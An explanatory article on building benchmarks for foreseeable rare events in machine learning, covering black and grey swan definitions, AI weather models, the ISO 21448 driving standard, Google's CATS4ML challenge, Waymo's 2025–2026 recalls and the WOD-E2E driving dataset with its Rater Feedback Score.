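# Benchmarking machine-learning models against foreseeable rare events

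## What a predictable rare event is

A foreseeable rare event is one that people know is possible but that happens so seldom that the data contain few or no examples of it, such as a Category 5 hurricane, the strongest class, or a blackout across a whole city. Such events are difficult for machine-learning models, which are computer programs that learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. When examples are scarce, a model has little to learn from and people have little to check it with. An ordinary test may not include the event at all. Researchers have therefore begun to build tests for rare events that they can name in advance.

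Road traffic offers simple examples of predictable rare events. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) describes the many forms a stop sign can take. A self-driving car must obey a sign that is leaning, half hidden or shown on an LED panel. It should ignore one that a traffic officer is holding upside down, or one on an open gate, somebody's shirt or the side of a bus. *Unsolved ML safety problems* (Hendrycks, 2021), a summary for a wider audience, adds an ambulance in front of a green light and birds on the road. Predicting the upside-down sign takes no unusual foresight, but a car's software may still get it wrong, and the usual tests would probably not reveal the fault.

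### Training sets, test sets and benchmarks

Suppose engineers are building a model that determines from a camera image whether a car must stop. They start with a training set of images labeled with the right answers, and a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers. The engineers set aside other labeled images as a test set. The share of test images the model gets right estimates how well it will do in use, provided that the images it receives in use come from the same distribution, meaning the same mix of situations in the same proportions.

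Suppose one image in ten million shows an officer holding a sign upside down. A test set of 100,000 images has about one chance in a hundred of containing such an image. If it does contain one and the model gets it wrong, the score drops by a thousandth of a percentage point, so a model can fail on the upside-down sign every time and still have an excellent score.

A benchmark is a shared test with a fixed task, test cases and scoring method, so that researchers can compare models. In 2019 Hendrycks and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich built one called ImageNet-C. They took the evaluation images of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and applied 75 corruptions to them, including noise, blur and artificial weather. Researchers train models on ordinary ImageNet pictures and test them on the corrupted ones. Because the list of corruptions is fixed, researchers can't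 report only those on which a favoured method does well.

The gap between clean training pictures and damaged test pictures is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. An input unlike the training data is called out-of-distribution. The roads may not have changed since the engineers collected their images, and the collection may have been too small to include the upside-down sign, but the model is no better prepared for it.

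### Black swans and known unknowns

Much of the vocabulary for rare events comes from outside computing. Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, starts with the old European belief that all swans were white, which ended when travellers saw black ones in Australia. He defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It lies outside regular expectations because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility", it has an extreme impact, and people afterwards invent explanations that make it look predictable.

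Under that definition, a "predictable black swan" is a contradiction, because if someone can list an event beforehand, something pointed to its possibility. Barth and Schreft (2025), in *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, find a related tension in the popular use of the term for anything both rare and unpredictable. People can only say how rare an event is if they already consider it possible. Barth and Schreft therefore drop rarity from the definition and keep "black swan" for events outside what people commonly believed could happen. A hundred-year storm does not qualify, because someone has already estimated how often such storms occur.

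In a 1921 book, the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people can measure or estimate the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they cannot. An insurer who prices cover against car accidents deals with risk. Barth and Schreft observe that Knight never stated whether people facing uncertainty know which events are possible, though his text implies that they do.

Donald Rumsfeld, then the US secretary of defense, popularised the terms "known unknown" and "unknown unknown" at a press briefing in February 2002, although defence contractors had used them since the 1960s. A known unknown is something people know they do not know, while an unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody involved has thought to list. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) describe unknown unknowns as possibilities that people never imagine, so nobody judges how probable they are. Usage varies, and Econbrowser's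 *On Known Unknowns and Unknowns Unknowns* (2019) reports a World Bank framework in which "known unknowns" are risks with a known distribution, which is close to what Knight called risk.

Barth and Schreft describe a grey swan as a known unknown with large and widespread effects. People know that this kind of event can occur, but not when the next one will come or what form it will take. After a grey swan, experts adjust the numbers in their models of how the world works, whereas a black swan forces them to rebuild the models. Once a black swan has occurred, later events of its kind are grey swans. On this account, the first pandemic in history was a black swan, and it made people aware that there could be others.

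This is also the sensible reading of "predictable black swan", which usually means an event whose kind is known but whose timing, severity or exact form is not. The engineers know that officers sometimes override signs, but not on which street it will happen, in what light, or how much of the sign the officer's arm will cover. A test designer can therefore build the test around the known kind of event and vary the unknown details from one test case to the next.

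Writers on AI safety have not always distinguished predictable rare events from black swans. Hendrycks and colleagues proposed benchmarks to help systems withstand black swans, but Hendrycks later called black swans "essentially unpredictable unknowns" in the textbook chapter *Safety Engineering*. A benchmark can contain only events that somebody thought of. It is an empirical question whether practice on those events also helps systems handle ones that nobody thought of.

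### Foreseeable to whom

Taleb argues that no definition of a black swan could hold for every observer. The attacks of September 11, 2001, for example, were a black swan for many people but not for the men who planned them. To avoid this subjectivity, Barth and Schreft measure surprise against common opinion instead of any one person's beliefs. Their survey of usage shows how hard agreement is, since different authors have called the COVID-19 pandemic a black swan, a grey swan and, in Taleb's case, a white swan, meaning an event of great impact that was certain to come.

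With a machine-learning model, the disagreement can arise because what the makers know differs greatly from what the training data contain. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) applies Rumsfeld's terms to the system itself. Known unknowns are the uncertain aspects of the world that the system can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns are the aspects that its internal models leave out. In that usage, an upside-down stop sign can be an unknown unknown for a self-driving car even if the engineers who built it are familiar with such signs.

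Dietterich also explains why the engineers cannot just put everything they know into the system. Nobody can list every precondition of even a simple action. A car engine starts if there is fuel, if the battery is charged, if each component works, and also if there is no potato in the tail pipe. And a model that did represent everything would need an impossible amount of data, by a rough rule from the theory of machine learning:

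error rate ∝ model complexity ÷ size of the training set

If complexity grows a hundredfold, the training set must also grow a hundredfold to keep the error the same. Every system therefore acts on incomplete knowledge of the world, and some of what is missing will be familiar to people.

Weather research shows the same shift in reference point, from the historical record to the training set. *Grey swan tropical cyclones* (Lin and Emanuel, 2015) defines grey swan storms as high-impact storms that people would not predict from history alone but may foresee by combining historical data with physical knowledge. By this definition, Hurricane Katrina (2005) was not a grey swan despite its destruction, because earlier studies had anticipated its impact on New Orleans. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines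 a grey swan as any physically possible event too rare to appear in the training set.

Under the later definition, researchers can create a grey swan by deleting data. Sun and colleagues removed strong tropical cyclones from the training years 1979–2015, and the resulting model could not accurately forecast the Category 5 storms of 2018–2023. The storms were out-of-distribution for the model only because its training data lacked strong cyclones, which meteorologists already knew existed. *Beyond the record* (2026), however, disputes that AI weather models generally fail beyond past extremes.

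### Three grades of foreseeability

Most rare events fall into one of three grades, depending on how well the available data cover them. An event may appear in the data a few times, appear only in another place or setting, or not appear at all, though people can still derive it from causes they understand.

For a weather model trained on the full record, Category 5 hurricanes belong to the grade "seen a few times". Sun and colleagues counted 20 such storms worldwide in their six test years, and the full training data included storms about as strong. Performance on events at this grade is hard to judge because there are so few of them. If a model does badly on two of the 20 storms, it may be weak, or those two may have been unusually hard.

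The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was heavier than any in the training data for that area, but not for other regions. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation*, averaged the rainfall over a square 100 kilometres wide around the city and found a 12-hour peak of 60 millimetres, compared with a maximum of 33 in the training data for that square. The same data included many storms of the same physical type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with as much rain or more. Five days ahead, the AI model GraphCast forecast a peak of 55 millimetres, while another model, FuXi, stayed below 33. Relevant examples from other regions therefore do not guarantee a good forecast. It is also not certain that they explain GraphCast's success, because testing this by retraining the model without them would have cost too much. The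 review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) uses the Dubai case to caution that "record-breaking" weather at one location may not be new to the training data as a whole.

A violent cyclone in the Persian Gulf is the best example of a "never seen but derivable" event. Nobody has ever recorded a tropical cyclone of any strength there, though Cyclone Gonu made landfall at the Gulf's mouth in 2007. Lin and Emanuel generated many statistically plausible states of the large-scale atmosphere and used a physical model to work out which storms could develop in them. They simulated 3,100 storm surges for Dubai. Surges of about 4 metres had a yearly probability of roughly 1 in 10,000, and the highest reached 7.4 metres, from a storm with winds of 115 metres per second. When Lin and Emanuel published their study in August 2015, the most intense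 tropical cyclone on record anywhere was Typhoon Haiyan in 2013, with winds of 87 metres per second.

The wind speed affects the classification. An ordinary cyclone in the Gulf would count as "seen only in another place" for a model trained on the whole globe, but no data set contains a storm of 115 metres per second. A predictable rare event can also be much closer to recorded events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, slightly changed the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. The altered storm followed a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which hit the US East Coast in 2012, and had a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's.

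A derived event is only as credible as its derivation. In the same study, Lin and Emanuel estimated that a surge like the one at Tampa, Florida, in 1921 returns every 100 to 300 years. When they allowed storm size to vary instead of fixing it at its average, the estimate fell to as little as 60 years. Estimating a grey swan's probability moves it some way from Knight's uncertainty towards Knight's risk, but the estimate may be quite imprecise.

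The place of a fourth example, the upside-down stop sign, on the scale depends on the data a company has. A company with a large fleet may have a few recordings of it. A smaller one may have only pictures from photo collections, taken by pedestrians at close range. A third may have neither, but still derive the case from the rule that an officer's signals override a sign. Because a grade applies to an event and a particular data set together, a test result means little unless the testers know what the model was trained on.

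### Long tails and heavy tails

"Long tail" has two meanings, and the difference affects what a test has to include. In the sense that fits stop signs, a long tail consists of many kinds of case that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of what a system meets. If there are 1,000 kinds of odd road scene and each turns up once in a million miles, a car meets an odd scene every 1,000 miles on average, or about 12 in a year of 12,000 miles. If a developer records a million miles of driving, each kind still has a 37 percent chance of never appearing. About 370 kinds will therefore be missing from the recordings, and a car will meet one of them every 2,700 miles or so.

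A quantity is heavy-tailed if its few largest values make up most of the total. For example, an insurer might pay for 100 small fires a year at $10,000 each, a $20 million fire once a decade and a $1 billion fire once a century. On average, the small fires cost $1 million a year, the once-a-decade fire $2 million and the once-a-century fire $10 million. More than three quarters of the expected loss comes from an event that has a 90 percent chance of not appearing in a ten-year record. Preventing all the small fires would eliminate 99.9 percent of fires but less than 8 percent of the expected loss.

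The essay *What's Hard About Long Tails?* extends the insurance example to losses so heavy-tailed that their expected value is infinite. The company fixes the causes of fires as they come up and gets rid of 95 percent of them. Its expected loss is still infinite, and it no longer has the medium-sized fires that used to serve as warnings.

The share of kinds that a model handles is a reasonable summary of its performance on the road scenes, where a good test needs breadth, but it would be misleading for the fires, where the single largest kind matters more than all the others combined. The literature often doesn't separate these two cases. Hendrycks and colleagues use "long tail" both for stop signs and for the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes, and *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course* refers to the "long tailed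 distributions" that black swans come from. Some problems have both features. A power grid can fail in many unusual ways, and a handful of those could account for most of the damage.

### The research agenda of 2021

Robustness benchmarks such as ImageNet-C already existed when Hendrycks and colleagues published their list of open problems in 2021. They argued that more data had not solved rare cases, since models trained on internet data and on petabytes of driving recordings still mishandled unusual road scenes. They expected future systems to work in settings more complicated than a road. They also thought that matching human performance would be too low a bar, because people had coped badly with the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19.

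They asked researchers to build more benchmarks and simulated environments that would find where systems break and show whether they would work properly in possible future scenarios. The tests were to include new and extreme distribution shifts and long-tail events, especially ones that people also find hard. The authors preferred "wild" shifts, which cause large drops in accuracy, to "mild" ones. Where real cases were lacking, builders could use artificial data that reproduced the structure of real rare events.

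They also asked for tests that went beyond image classification, including tests for errors such as a digital assistant competently booking a flight to the wrong city. They suggested interactive environments where a sudden shock permanently changes later events, and others where a system's outputs alter its surroundings and create feedback loops.

The agenda is short and leaves the method to the benchmark builders. Two teams could follow it faithfully and produce tests with no events in common, and they would have no way to judge from the agenda which team had chosen the better events.

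## Deciding which rare events to test

To defend a choice of events, a test builder needs a list of candidates and a reason for including each one. Candidates come from past accidents, experts who study how a system could go wrong, physical reasoning about what is possible, and organised searches for failures.

### Where candidates come from

Past accidents are the easiest place to start. When a company recalls vehicles in the United States, it reports the defect to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes how some robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and then set off again before the lights had gone out. This sequence is more useful to a test designer than knowing only that a school bus was involved, because a test that ended once the car had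 stopped would have missed the fault. But accident records only cover past failures, and a new system may fail in new ways.

Hazard analysis looks for weaknesses in a system and for circumstances that could turn them into dangerous behaviour. Safety engineers call the weakness a functional insufficiency and the circumstance a triggering condition, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. A weakness can lie in the specification or in the system's technical abilities, according to *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024). The specification is incomplete if it doesn't cover what a car should do when an officer holds a stop sign upside down. If it does cover that case but the camera cannot make out the officer against a low sun, the weakness is in the car's abilities. Analysts can look separately at the parts of the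 system that sense, plan and act, so a single street scene may yield several entries in the analysis. They then write test scenarios around the weaknesses they suspect, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes. They will miss any weakness they have no reason to suspect, which is a particular problem with learned models because no programmer wrote the rules these models follow.

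Physical reasoning can identify possible rare events without an accident or a suspected weakness to start from. Lin and Emanuel, for example, used it to simulate cyclones in the Persian Gulf. The reasoning can be much simpler for events on the road. A delivery van is taller than a police officer, so it can hide an officer who is directing traffic. This method produces many possible events but gives little guidance on which ones matter.

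### The four areas of ISO 21448

The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448 gives engineers a way to keep track of such a list. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions. ISO 21448 deals with cars that work as designed and still do something dangerous, a field that engineers call "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The resulting four areas look like this, with invented examples:

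| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An officer waves the car through a red light, and testers have confirmed that it obeys. | A van hides the officer, and testers have seen the car drive off too early. |
| **Unknown** | Nobody has thought of an officer signalling with a torch, but the car would obey. | Nobody has thought of an officer on horseback, and the car would ignore the signal. |

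Testing is meant to reduce the number of hazardous scenarios, starting with the unknown ones. Developers drive on real roads or in simulators, looking for unlisted scenarios that make the car misbehave. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes how such a scenario, once found, becomes a known hazardous one. The developers can then change the software or restrict where the car drives, and test again. If the car now behaves safely, the scenario is reclassified as known and non-hazardous. A company that searches harder may therefore have more known hazards for a while than one that barely searches.

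According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not the risk they pose. As with the insurer's fires, a company could deal with nearly all of its known hazards and still have most of the risk left.

Developers must assess the risk of known scenarios explicitly. For unknown scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the car is unlikely to meet a dangerous one. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) notes that the SOTIF standard sets no figures for this and suggests 16 methods of evaluating the remaining risk.

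The sorting involves judgement. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that neither standard defines "hazardous behaviour", although ISO 21448 uses the term throughout. A robotaxi that stops in the middle of a flooded junction has hit nothing but may be blocking an ambulance, so two companies could put that scenario in different columns.

### CATS4ML: a public hunt for failures

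Developers who search for unknown failures tend to look where they already expect trouble. Google's CATS4ML challenge (Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning) opened the search to outsiders. It ran from January to April 2021 and used Open Images, a collection of about nine million machine-labelled pictures. Participants looked for pictures they thought an image classifier would mislabel. To keep the task manageable, the organisers limited it to 23 of the roughly 20,000 labels, including "bird", "muffin", "nurse" and "funeral".

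*Is a picture of a bird a bird* (Parrish, Laszlo and Aroyo, 2023) reports that ten people took part in the challenge and submitted more than 14,000 picture-label pairs. Of these, 13,683 used one of the 23 labels, and 10,668 remained after the organisers removed duplicates. *Adversarial Test Set for Image Classification*, another account of the challenge, gives a round figure of 13,000 submissions and calls the result a "black-swan benchmark test set". The name fits loosely at best, because the failures were known once participants had submitted them and the organisers had checked them, even if they were unknown before.

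The organisers asked professional raters in the United States, India and Canada whether each label applied to its picture. At least 66 percent of the raters agreed on 6,564 picture-label pairs. The organisers then compared the raters' answers with the outputs of six Google image models. At least one model was wrong on about 73 percent of the pairs, and all six were wrong on 710.

The raters also gave reasons for the errors in 4,671 pairs that had fooled at least one model, and could name more than one reason per pair. The most common was an unusual depiction of the object (1,768 pairs), followed by a misleading background (1,294) and a resemblance to something else (1,083). Among the 710 pairs that fooled every model, resemblance was the most common reason, with 389. For example, participants submitted 539 pairs with the label "muffin", and the raters found that 428 of them clearly did not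 show one. These categories are arguably more useful than the individual pictures, because a test builder can use them to look for new cases with other objects.

Because the participants chose pictures for their difficulty, the 73 percent does not estimate how often the models fail in ordinary use. The counts also do not show which labels are hardest. There are 2,781 pairs for "bird" and 45 for "nurse", a difference that may largely reflect what ten people chose to search for. This kind of search can show that a type of failure exists, but estimating how common it is requires other evidence.

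Another 4,104 pairs had no answer that enough raters agreed on. Some answers also changed with the wording of the question. In one group, 74 percent of raters said a picture did not show a canoe, but 71 percent of a second group, who had learned that a model labelled it a canoe, agreed with the label. A picture like that can't serve as an ordinary test case, because it has no settled answer to mark the model against. Rare road events can have the same problem, so test builders need to agree on what the car should do before they add an event to the list.

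### How finely to divide events

The description "an officer directs traffic by hand" can cover several different events. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what happens if the car loses sight of the officer, if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer, or if the detour leads onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to drive. A car that always obeys a clearly visible officer could still fail in all three cases, because the first requires it to remember an instruction, the second to judge someone's authority, and the third to resolve a conflict between two rules.

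Dividing events more finely requires more test cases, because each variant needs its own, and real examples are already scarce. It can also distort the score. Suppose a test weights ten events equally, and the builders split one of them into ten variants. If every entry on the new list has equal weight, the split event makes up 10 of the 19 entries and accounts for 53 percent of the score instead of 10 percent. Builders can avoid this by averaging over the variants of each event before they average over events.

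A reasonable rule is to split an event into separate entries where the correct response changes or where the system is likely to fail for a different reason. An officer who disappears behind a van should have a separate entry, but an officer in a different hat probably shouldn't, unless the car identifies officers by their hats.

### How severe to make them

The severity of a rare event matters because it can change the correct response. On a flooded road, a car can drive through a puddle, should slow down for somewhat deeper water and must stop before water it can't cross. A test with only puddles and water two metres deep leaves out the depths at which the decision is difficult.

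The test must also check the right part of the response, which may be what the system does after it detects the event. On April 20, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. It would have passed a test that measured only whether it detected the flood.

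Natural hazards often have no obvious upper limit. If the builders of a storm-surge test for Dubai stop at about 4 metres, they accept, by Lin and Emanuel's estimate, a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of a higher surge than any in the test. They should state that choice, since readers can't tell from the phrase "extreme storm surge" alone where the test ends.

### Which combinations to include

Rare conditions can also coincide, and a system that copes with each of them separately may fail when they occur together. Suppose a list contains 20 conditions, such as heavy rain, failed traffic lights, a closed lane and an officer in the road. The number of ways to choose three of them is:

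(20 × 19 × 18) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 1,140

Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 groups of four. With 40 conditions, the number of triples rises to 9,880. If each of the original 20 conditions has three levels of severity, every triple has 27 versions, which makes 30,780 test cases.

Combinations of conditions should be included even though each one is very rare. If each of the 20 conditions independently affects 1 percent of trips, any particular triple occurs in about one trip in a million, but about one trip in 1,000 involves at least three of the conditions. Some triples are much more common than this calculation suggests, because real conditions aren't independent. A storm can bring rain, floods and fallen trees, and a blackout that puts out the traffic lights also brings out officers to direct traffic.

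Test builders can reduce the number of runs by putting more conditions into each one. A run with six conditions contains 20 different triples, so 57 runs would cover all 1,140 if no triple appeared twice. Some overlap is unavoidable, so the actual number is higher. But when the car fails such a run, the builders still have to find out which conditions were responsible. One condition can also mask another. If the fog is so dense that the car can't see the officer, the run can't test whether the car understands hand signals.

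Another approach is to sample from the possible scenarios. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* covers methods that sample the details of a scenario and others that sample interactions between its features. Random sampling may miss the few combinations that matter most, so it makes sense to add combinations that hazard analysis gives a specific reason to worry about. For example, a van and a traffic officer are worth testing together because the van can hide the officer, while rain and a stop sign printed on a shirt have no such obvious connection.

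### Waymo's listed failures in 2026

Listing an event does not ensure that a system can handle it, as several Waymo incidents in 2026 show. In June, the company filed a recall of 3,871 vehicles over freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six incidents in Phoenix in April, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered an active construction zone.

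Waymo said that in the May incidents its software gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If the priorities were to blame, the failure arose because a construction zone and another hazard occurred together, and a test with cones but no other hazard nearby might not have exposed it.

Waymo began to install new software on June 16, resumed freeway driving on June 25 and had updated every affected car by June 29. The update helped cars recognize construction zones better, gave those zones higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be inside one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone.

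*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight further closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways, and on November 18 Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. The next day it filed another recall over closed lanes but did not yet have a software fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

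By then, "closed freeway lane" had been a known hazard for months. Either the June update had not fully fixed the original fault, or the cars were encountering kinds of closure that it didn't cover. In the first case, the existing scenarios need more runs, and in the second, the list needs to divide closures into more specific types.

The California regulator also cited a car that tried to pass highway patrol vehicles as they set up a rolling road block, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan had never heard of the practice before moving to California, but understood from the flashing lights and the swerving that drivers should stay back. The manoeuvre was routine for the police, so they could have put it on a list of events to test.

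Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It came after a collision in which a car followed an officer's directions and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed a software update for the problem on November 6, about two weeks before filing the recall. The two recalls together appear to cover the company's whole driverless fleet of 4,488 vehicles, Rivers reports.

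A fix can also fall short for an event as familiar as a stopped school bus. In November, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's late-2025 software update had worked. According to Claims Journal, most of the violations that prompted the inquiry happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

After the incident on April 20, Waymo first dealt with floods by keeping its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. The company had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet before heavy rain reached the Bay Area on November 18, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* in The Machine Record, a register of robot incidents compiled from press reports. But several cars still could not get through flooded streets in San Francisco and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis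 get stuck* (2026). Waymo then suspended the service, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) confirms. Before the next storm, on November 23, it stopped service at 4 a.m. as a precaution, according to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

The November cars were stuck on city streets, while the April recall concerned faster roads, so the defects may have been different. In both cases, a restriction helped only if the company applied it before the water arrived. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* argues that a self-driving car must be safe within the conditions its makers approved, and that someone, by default the car itself, must also keep it from operating outside them. A flood test should therefore include roads that become impassable after the trip has started.

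None of this means that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers have, and no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents in the autumn. But a low overall crash rate, though strong evidence about ordinary driving, reveals little about any one rare event. Suppose human drivers have 100 serious crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars have five. If poor handling of closed lanes added one more crash, Waymo would still have 94 percent fewer.

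The incident counts are similarly limited because they leave out the closures that the cars handled correctly. The 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9 amount to a failure rate of about 1 percent if the fleet met 1,000 closed lanes in that period, but only about 0.01 percent if it met 100,000. To compare the cars with human drivers on this event, investigators would also need to know how often people drive into closed lanes.

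## Collecting rare cases from records and making them in simulation

Once a rare event is on the list, test builders need examples of it. They can search existing recordings, which contain only events that sensors captured, or simulate cases that were never recorded, though the simulation may be inaccurate.

### Searching Waymo's driving logs

Waymo's cars record far more driving than anyone could watch. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company searched its logs to build the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, a public collection of unusual road scenes. End-to-end driving systems plan a path directly from camera images, without separate programs for detecting objects and predicting their movements.

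The search begins with labels that Waymo's software has already attached to the logs, such as the positions and tracks of other road users. Automatic rules then pick out particular situations, including uniformed pedestrians directing traffic, cyclists losing control and flooded roads. Gemini, a Google model that handles images as well as text, also searches for certain rare objects. Finally, people review the results and discard ordinary driving.

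Xu and colleagues tried this on 6,391,012 miles of logs. The automatic stage kept 6,888 miles, about 0.1 percent. Reviewers kept 30 percent of those, which leaves about 2,070 miles, or 0.03 percent of the total. The competition page, Waymo's *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, puts the frequency below 0.003 percent, but the trial's mileage works out to about 0.03 percent.

The published data set has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, or about 22 hours in total, although the paper gives 12. Each segment belongs to one of 11 categories: construction, intersections, pedestrians, cyclists, multi-lane manoeuvres, single-lane manoeuvres, cut-ins, debris and other foreign objects, special vehicles, "spotlight" scenes chosen by targeted search, and others. Waymo assigned 2,037 segments to training, 479 to validation (checking a system during development) and 1,505 to the final test, which includes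 some cities that appear nowhere else in the data. In the test, a system receives 12 seconds of driving from eight cameras and an instruction to go left, right or straight on, and must plan the next five seconds.

### How rare the scenes are

The 0.03 percent figure is the share of miles for all the categories together, so it does not show how often any single kind of event occurs. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would cover about four miles that fall into one of the categories. Most drivers have probably met something that belongs in the data set, even if they have never seen a marathon pass through a construction zone.

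Xu and colleagues compared their scenes with those in other data sets by showing front-camera images to Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the prompt, they described four tiers of rarity and asked for a score from 0 to 100, with reasons. The top tenth of the WOD-E2E scenes averaged about 93, and the data set scored well above the others throughout.

These scores measure how unusual a scene looks to Gemini, not how rarely it occurs. The prompt also covered complexity and risk, so a chaotic junction could score highly without being rare. A rare scene can also look ordinary, for example when a van has just hidden a traffic officer from the front camera. Gemini also helped to find the "spotlight" scenes, so models of the same family both selected and scored part of the data.

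### The Rater Feedback Score

Researchers often score a planned path by its average distance from the path the recorded car took. In an emergency, this average distance error (ADE) can be better for a dangerous plan than for a safe one. Suppose a rider has fallen off a scooter and the recorded car passed two metres to the left. A plan to pass two metres to the right is four metres from the recording at that point, while a plan to drive straight over the rider is only two metres from it, so the plan that hits the rider would get the better ADE.

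Some other methods calculate whether a plan would hit anything. They need the position and later movement of every object, which are hard to provide for a flock of birds. They may also penalise a car for leaving the road even when that is the safest option.

Xu and colleagues replaced distance from the recording with the Rater Feedback Score (RFS), which is based on human judgements of several possible paths. Raters first choose the critical moment in a scene. A prediction model then generates up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and software narrows them to a varied set, usually of fewer than 12. The raters pick three, at least one of which must be a good response, and score each out of 10. They deduct two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficient driving, and they deduct more if several faults occur together. A path needs at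 least 6 points to count as safe and feasible.

The test then compares the system's plan with the rated paths after three seconds and after five. Around each path is a trust region, a rectangle within which a plan earns the rater's full mark. At speeds of 11 metres per second or more, the rectangle extends 1 metre to either side after three seconds and 4 metres forwards and backwards. After five seconds the limits are 1.8 and 7.2 metres. They shrink at lower speeds, down to half. Outside the rectangle, the score falls quickly:

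score = rater's mark × 0.1^(r − 1)

Here *r* is the larger of two ratios, the sideways error and the lengthways error, each divided by its permitted error. For a path rated 10, a plan that is 1.2 metres off to one side after three seconds scores 6.3, and one that is 1.4 metres off scores 4.0. The test takes the best score over the three rated paths, averages the scores at the two moments and raises any result below 4 to 4. The leaderboard score is the mean of the 11 category averages.

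The floor of 4 makes the score hard to interpret as a measure of safety. A plan that ends in a crash and a harmless plan that resembles no rated path can both receive 4. If all scenes had equal weight, a system could average 8.1 by scoring 10 on 68 percent of them and 4 on the rest, or by scoring close to 8 on all of them.

A supplement to *WOD-E2E* (2026) compares RFS and ADE with outcomes in simulation. Researchers made a simulated car follow the rated paths while other road users reacted to it, and measured outcomes such as collisions and leaving the road. RFS identified the same best path as these outcomes 82 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for ADE. Because the car followed paths that people had already rated, the result supports the raters' judgement more than it supports the formula for plans that fall between those paths.

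The choice of critical moment may also make the test easier than it looks. Raters were told to choose a frame in which the car had already started to respond, and the system under test receives the car's recent speed and acceleration. If the car is braking, the system has a hint that something is wrong, even without recognising the hazard. This is a known weakness of driving tests. On nuScenes, an older data set, some methods do well by extending the car's past motion without using the camera images.

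### Leaderboard results

Waymo ran a formal competition in 2025 but not in 2026, although the leaderboards remain open, according to its *Challenges* page. Teams may submit results for the hidden test scenes up to six times every 30 days, which limits how far they can tune a system by trial and error.

The highest score published by early December 2026 was 8.135, in *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026). Seo and Joa used Alpamayo 1.5, an NVIDIA model that writes out its reasoning before it plans a path, and added a controller that adjusts how strongly the reasoning affects the plan. In November, *GGDriver* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reported 8.110 for a smaller system that examines the part of the image along each path it is considering. The best published score before these two was 8.079, from *DriveMA* (2026).

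| System | Year | RFS | Used RFS in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 2025 | 7.556 | No, used ADE |
| Poutine | 2025 | 7.986 | Yes |
| *DriveMA* | 2026 | 8.079 | Yes |
| GGDriver | 2026 | 8.110 | Yes |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with Seo and Joa's controller | 2026 | 8.135 | Yes |

The best score has risen by only 0.15 since Poutine's result in 2025. The developers of the leading systems trained them on the score, so some of that rise may come from the systems learning what earns a high score. DriveMA's developers, for example, trained it on the 479 validation scenes that have human marks. Seo and Joa's system scored 8.303 on 358 validation scenes but 8.135 on the hidden test. They had picked the version that scored highest on those 358 scenes, which tends to inflate the validation score, and the hidden scenes may also be harder.

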